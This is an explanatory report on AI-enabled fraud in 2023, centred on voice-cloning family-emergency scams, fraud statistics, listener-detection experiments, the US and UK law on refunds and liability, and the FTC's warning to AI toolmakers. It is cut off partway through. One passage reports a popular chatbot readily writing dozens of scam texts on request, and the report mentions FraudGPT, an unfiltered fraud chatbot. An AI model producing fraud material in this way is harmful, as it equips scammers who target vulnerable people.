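# AI-enabled fraud and calls to pause AI development: the regulatory proposals of 2023

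## AI-enabled fraud and the policy debate of 2023

Regulators and legislators in the United States and Europe spent much of 2023 considering how to respond to AI-enabled fraud, and whether companies should pause training of the most powerful AI models or need a government licence to continue. AI-enabled fraud is deception for money or data in which AI produces the voice, image, video or text that misleads the victim. The same officials often had to deal with both issues. In March, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, warned the public about cloned voices, and later that month it received a complaint asking it to halt further releases of GPT-4.

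OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier, on 14 March 2023. It was a stronger successor to the model behind ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had opened to the public on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT gave millions of people a free program that answers typed requests in fluent prose.

Voice cloning, which means producing speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of them, had a longer history. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) traces the computer techniques for making one speaker sound like another back some 65 years. It highlights that new systems in 2023 could copy a voice they had not been trained on, using between a few seconds and a few minutes of audio, and that companies sold access cheaply. Winters (2025), in *Scamplified*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America, gives a starting price of $5 a month. Winters also recounts a fraud from 2019, before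 the price fell, in which criminals imitated the voice of a German chief executive and got a British subsidiary to wire them $243,000. A fraud that large can pay for a lot of preparation, but a price of $5 a month makes it worthwhile to target individuals for smaller sums, for example by calling someone's grandmother.

### From a short recording to a phone call

A voice-cloning system has two main parts. The encoder turns a recording into a compact numerical description of how the speaker sounds, and the decoder combines that description with new text to produce speech in the speaker's voice. As *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains, the decoder can also work from a second recording instead of text, re-voicing what somebody else has said. The system needs only a short recording of the new voice because it has already learned from many other people how voices differ.

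Claims about how little audio is needed to clone a voice call for some caution. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* cites an experiment in which three seconds of audio gave an "85 % voice match". That is a similarity score, and it doesn't mean that the clone would fool 85% of listeners. AARP's *Detecting AI Fraud* also gives the three-second figure, attributing it to Vijay Balasubramaniyan, who runs a company that sells protection against voice fraud. He says that cloning a voice took 20 hours of recordings eight years earlier.

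The FTC (2023) described these calls in a consumer alert of 20 March. The scammer takes a short clip of a family member's voice, perhaps from a video posted online, and runs it through a cloning program. A grandparent then answers the phone and hears what sounds like a panicked grandson saying that he has wrecked the car, is in jail and needs money. Much of the rest of the scam predates voice cloning. According to the FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, callers may have taken names and addresses from social media or a hacked email account, and sometimes they guess. An accomplice may come on the line as a lawyer, police officer or doctor. The caller always wants immediate payment by wire transfer, cryptocurrency, payment app or gift card, because money sent in those ways is hard to get back.

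The cloned voice only has to get the victim past the first doubt, after which a person posing as a lawyer can do the talking. The FTC advises people not to trust the voice, but to hang up and call the relative on a number they know is genuine, or to reach the relative through someone else in the family. One reader who commented under the FTC's alert had already agreed on a code sentence with her grandsons, and others suggested that families choose a code word.

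Chatbots help with a different kind of fraud called phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted sender so that the reader clicks a link, gives up a password or pays a false bill. For years the standard advice was to look for bad spelling and odd phrasing. Chatbots remove both, and the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) warned that the tools correct human errors that might otherwise give a fraud away. Chatbots also save fraudsters time. When Winters asked a popular chatbot for texts in the style of a common emergency scam, it wrote 30 versions with different names, cities and real hospitals, and then readily went on to a hundred.

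Chatbots refuse some requests, mostly those that state a criminal purpose. Filtering is hard because a scammer can ask for a short, urgent message from a relative in hospital without revealing any such purpose. Some criminals have looked for tools with no filter. Winters mentions FraudGPT, a chatbot for sale on hidden websites, whose seller claimed more than 3,000 subscribers. That number comes from an advertisement by someone in the fraud business, so it deserves little trust.

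### How much AI-enabled fraud was there?

In 2023, nobody knew how much fraud involved AI-cloned voices. The FTC had good figures for impostor scams, in which the fraudster poses as a government body, a business, or a friend or relative. Americans reported losing $2.6 billion to these scams in 2022, out of nearly $8.8 billion lost to fraud of all kinds (FTC, 2023), and nearly $2.7 billion in 2023. But the agency sorted reports by the story the fraudster told and how the money was sent, not by the software used to produce the voice. Tech Newsday's *Beware of scammers using AI-generated voice clones, FTC warns*, summarising a public-radio report on the March alert, noted that the agency could not estimate how many people had lost money to cloned voices.

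It is hard to see how the FTC could have done so. A victim knows that the caller sounded like a grandson, but can't tell whether the voice was cloned, was an actor's, or only seemed familiar because the line was bad and the victim was frightened. There is seldom a recording to examine. The scam is also older than cheap cloning; one commenter under the FTC's alert described such a call from about five years earlier.

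Press cases have the same weakness. The best-known article of that spring appeared in the *Washington Post*, and Lifeboat Foundation's *They thought loved ones were calling for help* (2023) reproduces its main figures. In 2022 the FTC received over 36,000 reports of people swindled by someone posing as a friend or relative. Just over 5,100 of those frauds took place by telephone, and they cost the victims about $11 million. That is roughly 0.4% of all the money reported lost to impostors that year, and it includes calls whether or not the voice was cloned. Winters repeats another widely told case, in which an Arizona mother heard what sounded exactly like her daughter crying that "bad men" had her. The only evidence of cloning in the account is that the mother thought the voice was her daughter's.

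Three more years of FTC data show fraud growing fast, but the data still do not list AI-enabled fraud separately. The table's 2024 figures are from the FTC's early 2025 release, and the 2025 figures are from FTC (2026).

| Year | Reported losses, all fraud | Reported losses, impostor scams |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $8.8 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 2023 | about $10 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 2024 | $12.5 billion | $2.95 billion |
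| 2025 | about $16 billion | $3.5 billion |

Impostor losses rose by about a third between 2022 and 2025, while losses to all fraud rose by about four fifths. If cloned voices had been the main cause of the growth, one would expect impostor losses to have risen faster than the total. Simpler scams also explain some of the growth in impostor fraud. The FTC received more than a million reports of impostor scams in 2025, and attributes part of a 40% jump in government impersonation to text messages about unpaid road tolls. Scammers may have used chatbots to write some of those texts, but they can write fake toll notices without them.

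One figure from 2024 does fit the idea that frauds were becoming more convincing. The number of reports held steady that year, but the share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. A change in who files reports would produce the same pattern, and the FTC's data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports from the public online, received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of these losses, or about 70%. Typical schemes used AI-made videos of celebrities and company heads, or used AI-written chat to keep up thousands of conversations at once. Distress calls imitating a loved one's voice, the scam that featured most prominently in the warnings of 2023, accounted for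 a little over $5 million.

These figures could be too high or too low. They count any complaint in which the person filing it mentioned AI, so they could include a bogus trading scheme that advertised an "AI bot" but used no synthetic voice or text. They also leave out cases where victims didn't notice that AI was used. Investment fraud as a whole cost more than $8 billion, and the FBI takes the gap between that total and the AI-related losses as a sign that many victims do not realise AI played a part. That is probably true of some victims, but the gap alone doesn't show it, since it would be the same if most investment fraud still relied on human labour. In business email compromise, where a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, complaints that mention AI made up only 1% of losses of about $3 billion.

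### Can people hear the difference?

The family-emergency call would be a smaller problem if listeners could reliably detect a cloned voice, regardless of what the statistics left out. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested this ability in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, using 604 listeners in two groups and clones of 220 Americans' voices made with ElevenLabs' commercial service.

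The first group, 304 people who were not told that some clips were synthetic, heard two clips in a row and said whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. The median was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for two different people with similar voices. The second group, 300 people, heard single clips and judged which were AI-made. They caught 60.8% of the clones and correctly accepted 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. Barrington and colleagues also review earlier studies with older cloning tools, which found accuracy between 70% and 80%.

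The first task seems closer to a real scam. A grandmother who answers the phone isn't wondering whether her grandson is synthetic.

Listeners did even worse in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). A group of 50 labelled clones as human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. A separate group of 50 did much better with AI voices that were not modelled on a specific person, labelling 41% of those as human, compared with 81% of the real ones. Cloning a real person's voice therefore seems to make AI speech sound more human. However, Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have deprived listeners of cues they would otherwise use.

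A much larger experiment, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. When a clone was paired with a real recording of its source, listeners heard two different people in 41% of responses. They also heard two people about 31% of the time when both recordings were real and came from the same speaker on different occasions, so the clones raised the rate by about ten percentage points. Much of the 41% therefore reflects how poorly people match voices they don't know well, and in most trials the listeners could not name the speaker.

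Only one of the recent experiments used the scripts of scam calls. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 short clips, half of them AI-made, to 22 people, whose average accuracy was 37.5%. The exact figure is weak evidence because the study had so few listeners and used stock AI voices instead of clones. The listeners' reasons are more useful. They trusted pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human speaker, and the AI clips had all of these.

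None of the four experiments tested a close relative's voice over the telephone. A grandparent knows a grandchild's voice far better than these listeners knew the speakers they heard, which should make a fake easier to detect, but sobbing, a poor connection and fear should make it harder. Nobody has measured the net effect. Even in the more favourable results, listeners made so many errors that listening more carefully seems an inadequate safeguard, and the FTC's advice to call back on a known number looks right.

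### Frontier models, training and the idea of a pause

The second debate of 2023 was about AI systems that had not yet been built. Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. For the largest models, training takes months and a great deal of money, and it happens before anyone outside the company can use them. Developers measure it by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

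A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, as GPT-4 was in March 2023. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear. The voice-cloning services were never frontier models, since they used much smaller systems to do one job. A pause is a temporary halt to the training or release of models above a stated level, and a moratorium is a pause that a government imposes. Supporters of a pause worried about what the next generation of models might do, while fraud investigators were dealing with products already on sale.

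The main events of the year, in both debates, were these:

- **10 January:** China's rules on synthetic media (audio, images, video or text made or altered by AI) took effect.
- **14 March:** OpenAI released GPT-4.
- **20 March:** The FTC published its consumer alert on cloned voices and, the same day, a warning to companies that make AI tools.
- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause.
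- **30 March:** The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US advocacy group, filed its complaint about GPT-4 with the FTC.
- **31 March:** Italy's data-protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT. The service returned on 28 April.
- **16 May:** Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license powerful models.
- **15 August:** China's interim measures on generative AI took effect.
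- **8 September:** Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a plan to license AI developers.
- **30 October:** President Biden signed an executive order that required reports on models above a threshold of training compute.
- **1–2 November:** Governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety.
- **16 November:** The US Senate's committee on aging held a hearing on scammers' use of AI.
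- **8 December:** Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a provisional deal on the AI Act.

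## A cloned-voice scam call under the law of 2023

In an invented case set in October 2023, Ruth, a retired teacher in Ohio, answers the phone and hears what sounds like her grandson Daniel crying. The caller says he has crashed his car and is in jail in Indiana. A man who introduces himself as Daniel's lawyer then tells her that $9,000 will get Daniel out by evening if she tells no one. Ruth pays. That night she reaches the real Daniel, who has been at work all day. The caller had cloned his voice from a social media video.

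The caller had committed several crimes under existing US law. The law did much less to help Ruth get her money back, and the help she could expect depended on how she had paid.

### The caller

The obvious charge is wire fraud, a federal crime since 1952. The Ninth Circuit's *15.35 Wire Fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343)*, a model instruction for juries in the federal courts of the western states, lists four things that prosecutors must prove:

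1. The defendant knowingly took part in a scheme to get money or property through false statements or promises.
2. The statements were material, meaning that they could influence a person to part with money or property.
3. The defendant intended to deceive and cheat.
4. The defendant used an interstate or foreign wire communication, or caused someone to use one, for an essential part of the scheme.

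Ruth's caller satisfies the first three by pretending to be Daniel to get $9,000. An interstate telephone call satisfies the fourth, according to *941. 18 U.S.C. 1343—Elements of Wire Fraud*, an archived Department of Justice manual for prosecutors. If the call never left Ohio, the state's theft laws would still apply.

None of the four elements depends on how the caller produced the voice. A gifted mimic would be guilty of the same offence, so prosecutors do not have to show that the voice was a clone, which Ruth could not tell them. The Ninth Circuit instruction also requires no proof that anyone relied on a material lie or suffered harm from it, so the caller would have committed wire fraud even if Ruth had hung up. In May 2023, the Supreme Court narrowed the offence in *Ciminelli v. United States* to schemes aimed at traditional forms of property, but that still covers this call because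 the caller was after cash.

Federal identity-theft law also fits. It punishes using another person's "means of identification" to commit a crime, and a name is enough. The statutory definition also lists unique biometric data, including a voice print. If the caller said only "Grandma, it's me" and let Ruth supply the name, prosecutors might have to argue that a cloned voice counts as biometric data. This is one of the few places where voice cloning affects the charge, and it gives prosecutors an extra argument.

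Aggravated identity theft adds a mandatory two years to the sentence when someone misuses an identity while committing certain other crimes, including wire fraud. The Supreme Court also narrowed this offence in June 2023. In *Dubin v. United States*, a case about a healthcare business that had overbilled for a real patient, it held that the misuse of identity must be at the crux of the crime. A cloned-voice scam call plainly meets that test, because the fraud depends entirely on a lie about who is calling.

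The FTC could also bring a civil case under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. Under wording that Congress added to the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

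Deception is easier to argue than unfairness. Most people would act on a call from a grandson in jail, and the listeners in Barrington, Cooper and Farid's experiment usually took a cloned voice and its source for the same speaker. On unfairness, a defendant could argue that Ruth could have hung up and called Daniel. But a frightened person who recognises the voice and has been told to hurry has no obvious reason to do that, and the scheme has no benefit to set against her loss. Both tests would apply in the same way to a forged letter.

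Section 5 is weak in its remedies. Only the FTC can sue under it, so Ruth cannot. In April 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the agency had long used to win refunds in court allowed only orders to stop the conduct, though the FTC could still seek refunds by a slower route. It could seek fines from a first offender mainly where the conduct broke a specific rule, and in 2023 it had no rule aimed at people who pose as relatives.

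Daniel was also wronged, because somebody copied his voice. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 article by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the right of publicity, which protects people against unauthorised commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. That right fits Daniel's case less well than that of an actor whose voice is used in an advertisement, because the caller didn't use Daniel's voice to sell anything. States have since been adding civil and criminal liability for AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. These laws might give Daniel a claim, but it would be against the same defendant, who is still missing.

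### The bank, the payment app and the gift card

Unlike the caller, Ruth's bank is easy to find and can afford to repay her. Whether it must do so depends on whether the transfer counts as "unauthorised" under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that administers the rule. Its guidance, *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, defines an unauthorised transfer as one "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and from which the consumer gets no benefit.

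Suppose the fake lawyer tells Ruth he needs to confirm her account, and she reads him the code her bank has just texted her. He uses it to log in and send himself $9,000. Under the CFPB's guidance, the transfer is unauthorised because Ruth was tricked into sharing her login details. The bank must investigate promptly and correct the error within one business day of finding it. If Ruth reports the loss quickly, she bears at most $50 of it. The bank can't use her carelessness to increase her liability, and its terms can't waive the protection.

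Now suppose he persuades Ruth to type in the amount and press "send" herself. The lie and the $9,000 loss are the same, but Ruth initiated the transfer, so it was not unauthorised. The Atlanta Fed's *Battle over Consumer Liability for eP2P* (2022) explains that people in this position asked their banks for refunds under Regulation E and did not qualify. According to experts cited in American Banker's *Banks point to law enforcement for solutions in combating P2P fraud*, the bank does not have to investigate, because a payment the customer authorised does not count as an "error" under the rule.

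Consumer groups disputed this reading. Checkbook's *Banks Often Refuse to Help Victims of Zelle Scams* reports their view that the regulation clearly protects anyone whose money a fraudster has stolen. The banks' trade association answered that paying through an app is "like handing someone cash".

On the text of Regulation E and its official commentary, the banks had the better case. The commentary does offer the consumer groups one good argument. It treats a withdrawal that a robber forces someone to make at a cash machine as unauthorised, so a payment induced by fraud arguably should be too. But the commentary mentions fraud only where the fraudster uses it to obtain the card or login details and then makes the transfer himself. The drafting evidently took fraud into account without extending the protection to a customer who is deceived into making the payment.

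There are arguments for and against the text as policy. A bank might reasonably fear that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless and attract false claims. On the other side, Ruth can't see the caller's face or the history of the account she is paying. Her bank can see that a 78-year-old is sending $9,000 to an account she has never paid before, and the receiving bank may be able to see that the account opened last week.

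Losses to payment fraud were already large before voice cloning became cheap. PYMNTS's *P2P Payment Fraud Under Microscope as Lawmakers Seek Regulatory Solution* summarises a 2022 report by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Zelle, an instant-payment network run by a company that US banks jointly own. Four banks reported 192,878 scam cases, and Warren found that banks did not repay the vast majority of customers who were tricked into paying. Based on the four banks' figures, fraud was on course to exceed $255 million in 2022, up from $90 million in 2020.

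The three most likely ways for Ruth to pay compare as follows.

| How the money leaves | Main source of law | The caller gets into her account and pays himself | Ruth makes the payment herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank wire | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | Refund depends largely on whether the bank used reasonable security procedures | No right to a refund |
| Payment app | EFTA and Regulation E | Refund, less a small sum if she reports promptly | No right to a refund, though the provider may choose to give one |
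| Gift card | Mostly the card's own terms | Regulation E applies if he buys cards with her stolen debit card details | No right to a refund, though the issuer may freeze an unspent balance |

Courts had generally held that EFTA did not cover bank wires, and National Law Review lists such decisions from 2009 to 2022. Article 4A, a body of state law, governed them instead. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies to Consumer Wire Fraud* (2025) describes Article 4A's central questions as whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith. These questions do not help Ruth, because a security procedure checks that an order comes from the customer, and hers did. If the wire went abroad, a separate part of Regulation E would let her cancel it within 30 minutes of paying, provided nobody had yet collected the money. The caller's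 demand for secrecy helps him keep her from cancelling in time.

New York's attorney general has since challenged the treatment of wires in a suit against Citibank. In January 2025 a federal judge held that EFTA can apply to the debit from a consumer's account in connection with a fraudulent wire, and in September an appeals court agreed to review the ruling (Orrick, *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers*, 2025). At the April 2026 hearing, the judges seemed receptive to the bank's view that the law exempts wires altogether, according to Perera's *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (2026). The case was still undecided in May (Cozen O'Connor, *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies*, 2026).

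The ruling will matter to people whose accounts criminals break into. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, as updated in November 2026, makes customers responsible for transfers requested in their name "whether or not authorized", to the fullest extent the law permits. Where EFTA applies, it would override such a clause. But even a complete victory for New York would not help Ruth, because she authorised her wire.

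Regulation E does cover payment apps such as Zelle and Venmo, so much depends on whether a payment counts as "unauthorised". Many banks cap daily Zelle payments well below $9,000, so the caller might have to keep the story going for several days or move Ruth to a second app. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) found that Zelle payments are generally instant and irreversible, and that victims have usually lost the money by the time they realise what has happened.

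In June 2023 Zelle's member banks began refunding some victims of impostors under a new network policy. According to press reports, the policy covered scammers posing as a bank, a government agency or a service provider, which does not obviously include a caller posing as a grandson. In early 2024 senators complained that the policy did not make clear which scams qualified, according to JD Supra's *Congress Continues to Pressure Zelle*. In July 2026 a New York judge let the state's attorney general proceed with a suit accusing Zelle's operator of enabling more than $1 billion in scams (Pape, 2026, *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*).

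**Gift cards.** Ruth buys the cards in a shop and reads the numbers to the caller. The shop gives her what she paid for. Regulation E restricts gift card fees and expiry dates, but its protection against unauthorised transfers does not cover the balance on an ordinary store card. Her best hope of getting the money back is to call the issuer before the caller spends it. The cards usually hold no more than $500 each, so the caller needs at least 18 of them, and a cashier may ask Ruth what they are for.

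Victims can sue the bank for ignoring warning signs, but their prospects are poor. Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge threw out such a claim by a man who had lost nearly $4 million from family trusts. Congress has not changed the basic rule. In March testimony, *Statement for the Record*, Rust (2026) called EFTA's protection for scam victims "at best thin".

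### Mandatory refunds in the United Kingdom

UK judges reached much the same answer as American law. In July 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled on the case of Fiona Philipp, who had sent £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates on a fraudster's instructions. It held that a bank must carry out a customer's clear instruction, even when someone has deceived the customer into giving it. The court left regulators and Parliament to decide whether victims should get their money back.

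Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which became law that June, required the Payment Systems Regulator to make payment firms reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which someone deceives customers into making payments themselves. The rules took effect on 7 October 2024. The victim's bank must normally refund the money within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and then recovers half from the firm that received the payment. The regulator had announced a cap of £415,000 in December 2023 but lowered it shortly before the rules took effect, estimating that the smaller sum would still cover more than 99% of claims.

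A bank may keep back up to £100 of each claim, unless the customer was vulnerable to the fraud. It can refuse a claim if the customer was complicit or grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning about that payment. Gross negligence is hard to establish, and a vulnerable customer does not have to meet the standard of care. These rules partly address the worry about careless customers. They also mean that a bank must investigate a claim before refusing it, whereas an American bank can stop once it establishes who initiated the payment.

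Under these rules, a UK victim in Ruth's position who lost the equivalent of $9,000 (about £7,400) would probably get back all but £100. The rules cover only bank transfers within the UK, so she would get nothing under them if she had bought gift cards or sent the money abroad. They would not have covered Philipp's payments either. The rules were not yet in force in October 2023. Most large UK banks had signed a voluntary refund code in 2019 but applied it unevenly.

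Charging half the cost to the receiving firm may be the most useful part of the design. Scammers often open the receiving account with a false identity or pay its owner to use it. The bank that holds this account is better placed than Ruth's bank to notice money arriving from strangers and leaving within minutes, but under the US rules it has no comparable duty to repay her.

### The video site, the cloning tool and Section 230

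Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It protects a social network, for example, from most civil suits over what its users post. It does not protect the users themselves or block federal criminal prosecutions.

Section 230 hardly matters for the site that hosted Daniel's video. The video was genuine and he had posted it himself, so Ruth would have no good claim against the site even without that law. Section 230 would matter more if the scammer had sent his false message in a voice note, since she might then have tried to sue the messaging service that carried it.

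This matters even more in investment fraud, which accounted for most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025, because scammers often find their victims through paid advertisements. In June 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest to proceed with a suit against Meta over scam advertisements that used his likeness. Meta invoked Section 230, but the judge thought Meta's advertising tools might have contributed to the advertisements' content, in which case Section 230 would not protect the company.

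Whether Section 230 protects the cloning service is a newer question. The statute covers information from another "information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible, in whole or in part, for creating or developing the information. A service that helps to create the content is itself such a provider and has no immunity for it. In February 2023, during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and so would not be protected. The Court decided the case in May without interpreting Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, two of the law's original sponsors, said that it did not cover generative AI.

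Defenders of immunity pointed out that a chatbot responds to a user's request and draws on text that other people wrote. Courts had already protected search engines that automatically generate snippets and suggested searches, and the defenders saw a model as a more elaborate tool of the same kind. Under the leading test, however, a service loses immunity if it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. A chatbot that invents a false accusation seems to have done so, because neither the user nor any earlier author supplied the falsehood.

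Voice cloning is harder to classify. Ruth's caller wrote every word of the story, so the cloning service could compare itself to a word processor. But the words deceived her only because they came in Daniel's voice, which the service produced. The better argument seems to be that the service made a material contribution, though a court could find that it merely carried out its customer's instructions.

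Even if the service lost its immunity, Ruth would still have to show that it did something wrong, such as selling voice cloning without checking for consent when it could foresee the fraud. The FTC had its own theory of liability for toolmakers, the means and instrumentalities doctrine, but Ruth could not sue under it.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in June 2023 to remove Section 230 protection from claims involving generative AI, but it did not pass. In an early test case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI that same month after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. OpenAI won in May 2025 because the court found no defamation, so the court did not need to decide whether Section 230 applied.

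### Missing rules and missing offenders

The clearest gap in the law of 2023 was that a consumer tricked by a fraudster into making a payment had no right to a refund. Another was the FTC's trouble in winning refunds, and the reach of Section 230 was uncertain. The criminal law had no comparable gap, but the difficulty of enforcing it protected Ruth's caller. The police would have to identify him from a number he had probably faked, reach him in whatever country he was calling from, and recover money he had already moved.

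Consumer advocates made a similar distinction at the time. On 13 September 2023, more than 60 organisations wrote to the FTC and the CFPB about deepfake fraud, in a letter posted by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2023). They asked the agencies to step up enforcement of existing fraud laws and, on payments, to go beyond enforcement by ensuring that consumers "are protected when they are defrauded into initiating transactions". Two years later, NCLC (2025) was still calling for laws requiring payment firms to protect people from fraudulently induced charges.

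In a case from November 2026 that tests the claim about criminal law, federal prosecutors in New York charged Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit with stealing about $129 million by impersonating company heads and lawyers. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the group would email an accounting department in the chief executive's name and ask for help with a confidential transaction. On a phone or video call, they then used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes his image. Next they referred the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, whom they also impersonated, for instructions on wiring the money.

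Apart from its larger scale and office setting, this scheme resembles Ruth's call. In both, a familiar voice makes the request, a lawyer supplies the details, and secrecy stops the victim from checking. Both also use older methods, and prosecutors say Soall worked from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". The charges are wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering, all of which were available in 2023 and none of which is specific to AI. Wire fraud and money laundering each carry up to 20 years in prison.

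Reaching the defendants and the money was harder. Greig (2026) reports in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* that the alleged scheme ran from 2024 to 2026. Police arrested two of the men in Spain and the third in the UK, and US requests to extradite all three were pending in November. The money went to accounts in the United States, Europe, the UAE and China before the group converted it to cryptocurrency. Hazan, whom prosecutors accuse of running the laundering, had a 2008 conviction for conspiracy to commit bank fraud.

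The six victims Greig lists each lost between $2.6 million and $11.5 million. Losses of that size justify an investigation across several countries, but Ruth's loss of $9,000 does not unless the police can connect her call to many others. More than 14,000 people would have to lose $9,000 each for the total to reach $129 million.

One indictment is limited evidence that the criminal law was adequate. Prosecutors bring cases that fit existing statutes, so a case that failed because no offence fit it would not appear in the news. The charges are also still unproved. But the elements of wire fraud also suggest that the law was adequate, because it is difficult to construct a version of Ruth's call that they would not cover.

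Criminals who don't use cloned voices face the same laws and take comparable sums. The Department of Justice's *25 Defendants Convicted in International $215M Scam That Targeted 1,000+ Victims* (2026) describes a fraud that relied on hacked email accounts and had victims in 47 states and 19 countries. An Ohio jury convicted the last three defendants in April 2026 after a four-day trial. All three lived in Illinois or Georgia, where American police could arrest them.

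Where offenders are hard to arrest, the US government has turned to other tools. The Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* announces sanctions on operators in Cambodia and rewards for information that helps recover money from a compound in Burma. Mass arrests are sometimes possible, and the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* records one such operation in 2026.

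The same IRS release mentions a programme that does not depend on catching anyone. Since 2024 the FBI has looked for people in the middle of being defrauded by cryptocurrency investment schemes and warned them. By April 2026 it had reached almost 9,000 people and estimated that it had saved them $562 million, or about $62,000 each. That estimate rests on a guess about what the victims would otherwise have sent. But a warning works only before the money leaves, and a call like Ruth's may be over within the hour, so the FBI has no chance to warn her. Her bank does, and a duty to refund her would give it a strong reason to stop and ask about the payment. She could also get her $9,000 back even if nobody found the caller.

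## The FTC's warning to makers of AI tools, March 2023

Ruth's caller may be impossible to find, but the company that sold him the voice-cloning service is probably easier to trace. On 20 March 2023, the day it warned the public about cloned voices, the FTC also published *Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones*, a business blog post addressed to companies that sell such tools. The post warned that Section 5 can apply to anyone who makes, sells or uses a tool "effectively designed to deceive", even if deception is not its intended or only purpose.

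Michael Atleson, a lawyer in the agency's advertising division, wrote the post, according to IAPP's *FTC addresses deception through generative AI* (2023). In February, Atleson had written about companies that exaggerate what their AI can do, which he now called the "fake AI problem". The new post dealt with the "AI fake problem", in which people use AI that works well to deceive others.

### Atleson's four questions

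Atleson first asked developers, "Should you even be making or selling it?" He wanted them to consider, from the design stage onwards, how people could foreseeably misuse a product for fraud, and to keep it off the market if the risk was too high. This resembles the unfairness test in Section 5, which weighs injury to consumers against benefits. Few voice-cloning products would fail that test outright, since the FTC accepts that cloning can help people with impaired speech communicate in their own voice. The question applies more strongly to tools like FraudGPT, which has no obvious lawful customers.

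Atleson wrote that a company that does go ahead should take all reasonable precautions before release. He thought that warning customers about misuse, or telling them to disclose that a voice is synthetic, was "hardly sufficient to deter bad actors". He asked for durable, built-in protections that customers can't remove. He also suggested that developers ask whether a helpful tool needs to imitate a human.

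Atleson then asked whether companies were relying too much on detecting fakes after release. Researchers who build detectors are in an arms race with developers, and by the time someone spots a fake, the fraudster has often moved on. He also didn't think consumers should have to work out whether a voice was real. The experiments on human listeners support this view, since people missed many clones even when asked to look for them.

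Finally, he asked whether companies were misleading people about what they were seeing, hearing or reading. He was mainly addressing advertisers, some of whom were already using celebrity deepfakes. The FTC needs no new legal theory to act against faked endorsements, because the advertiser deceives consumers directly. It had already brought cases over fake dating profiles and fake followers.

A staff post sets out how the agency's lawyers read the statute. It does not have the force of law, so a company can't be fined just for ignoring it. To win a case, the FTC would have to prove a violation of Section 5 itself, and a judge could disagree with Atleson about what the section covers. Company lawyers still read such posts to learn what the staff may investigate, and a business that has seen one will struggle to argue later that it could not have foreseen the fraud.

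### The means and instrumentalities doctrine

A cloning company that is honest with its own customers has not deceived anyone directly. To hold it responsible for a customer's deception, the FTC would probably use the means and instrumentalities doctrine, which makes a business liable under Section 5 for supplying others with the means to deceive. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) gives a history of the doctrine. Ferguson was then a Republican member of the FTC and later became its chairman.

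The doctrine began with a case against the Winsted Hosiery Company, which sold garments falsely labelled as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought the garments knew the truth. In 1922 the Supreme Court rejected that defence because the company had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

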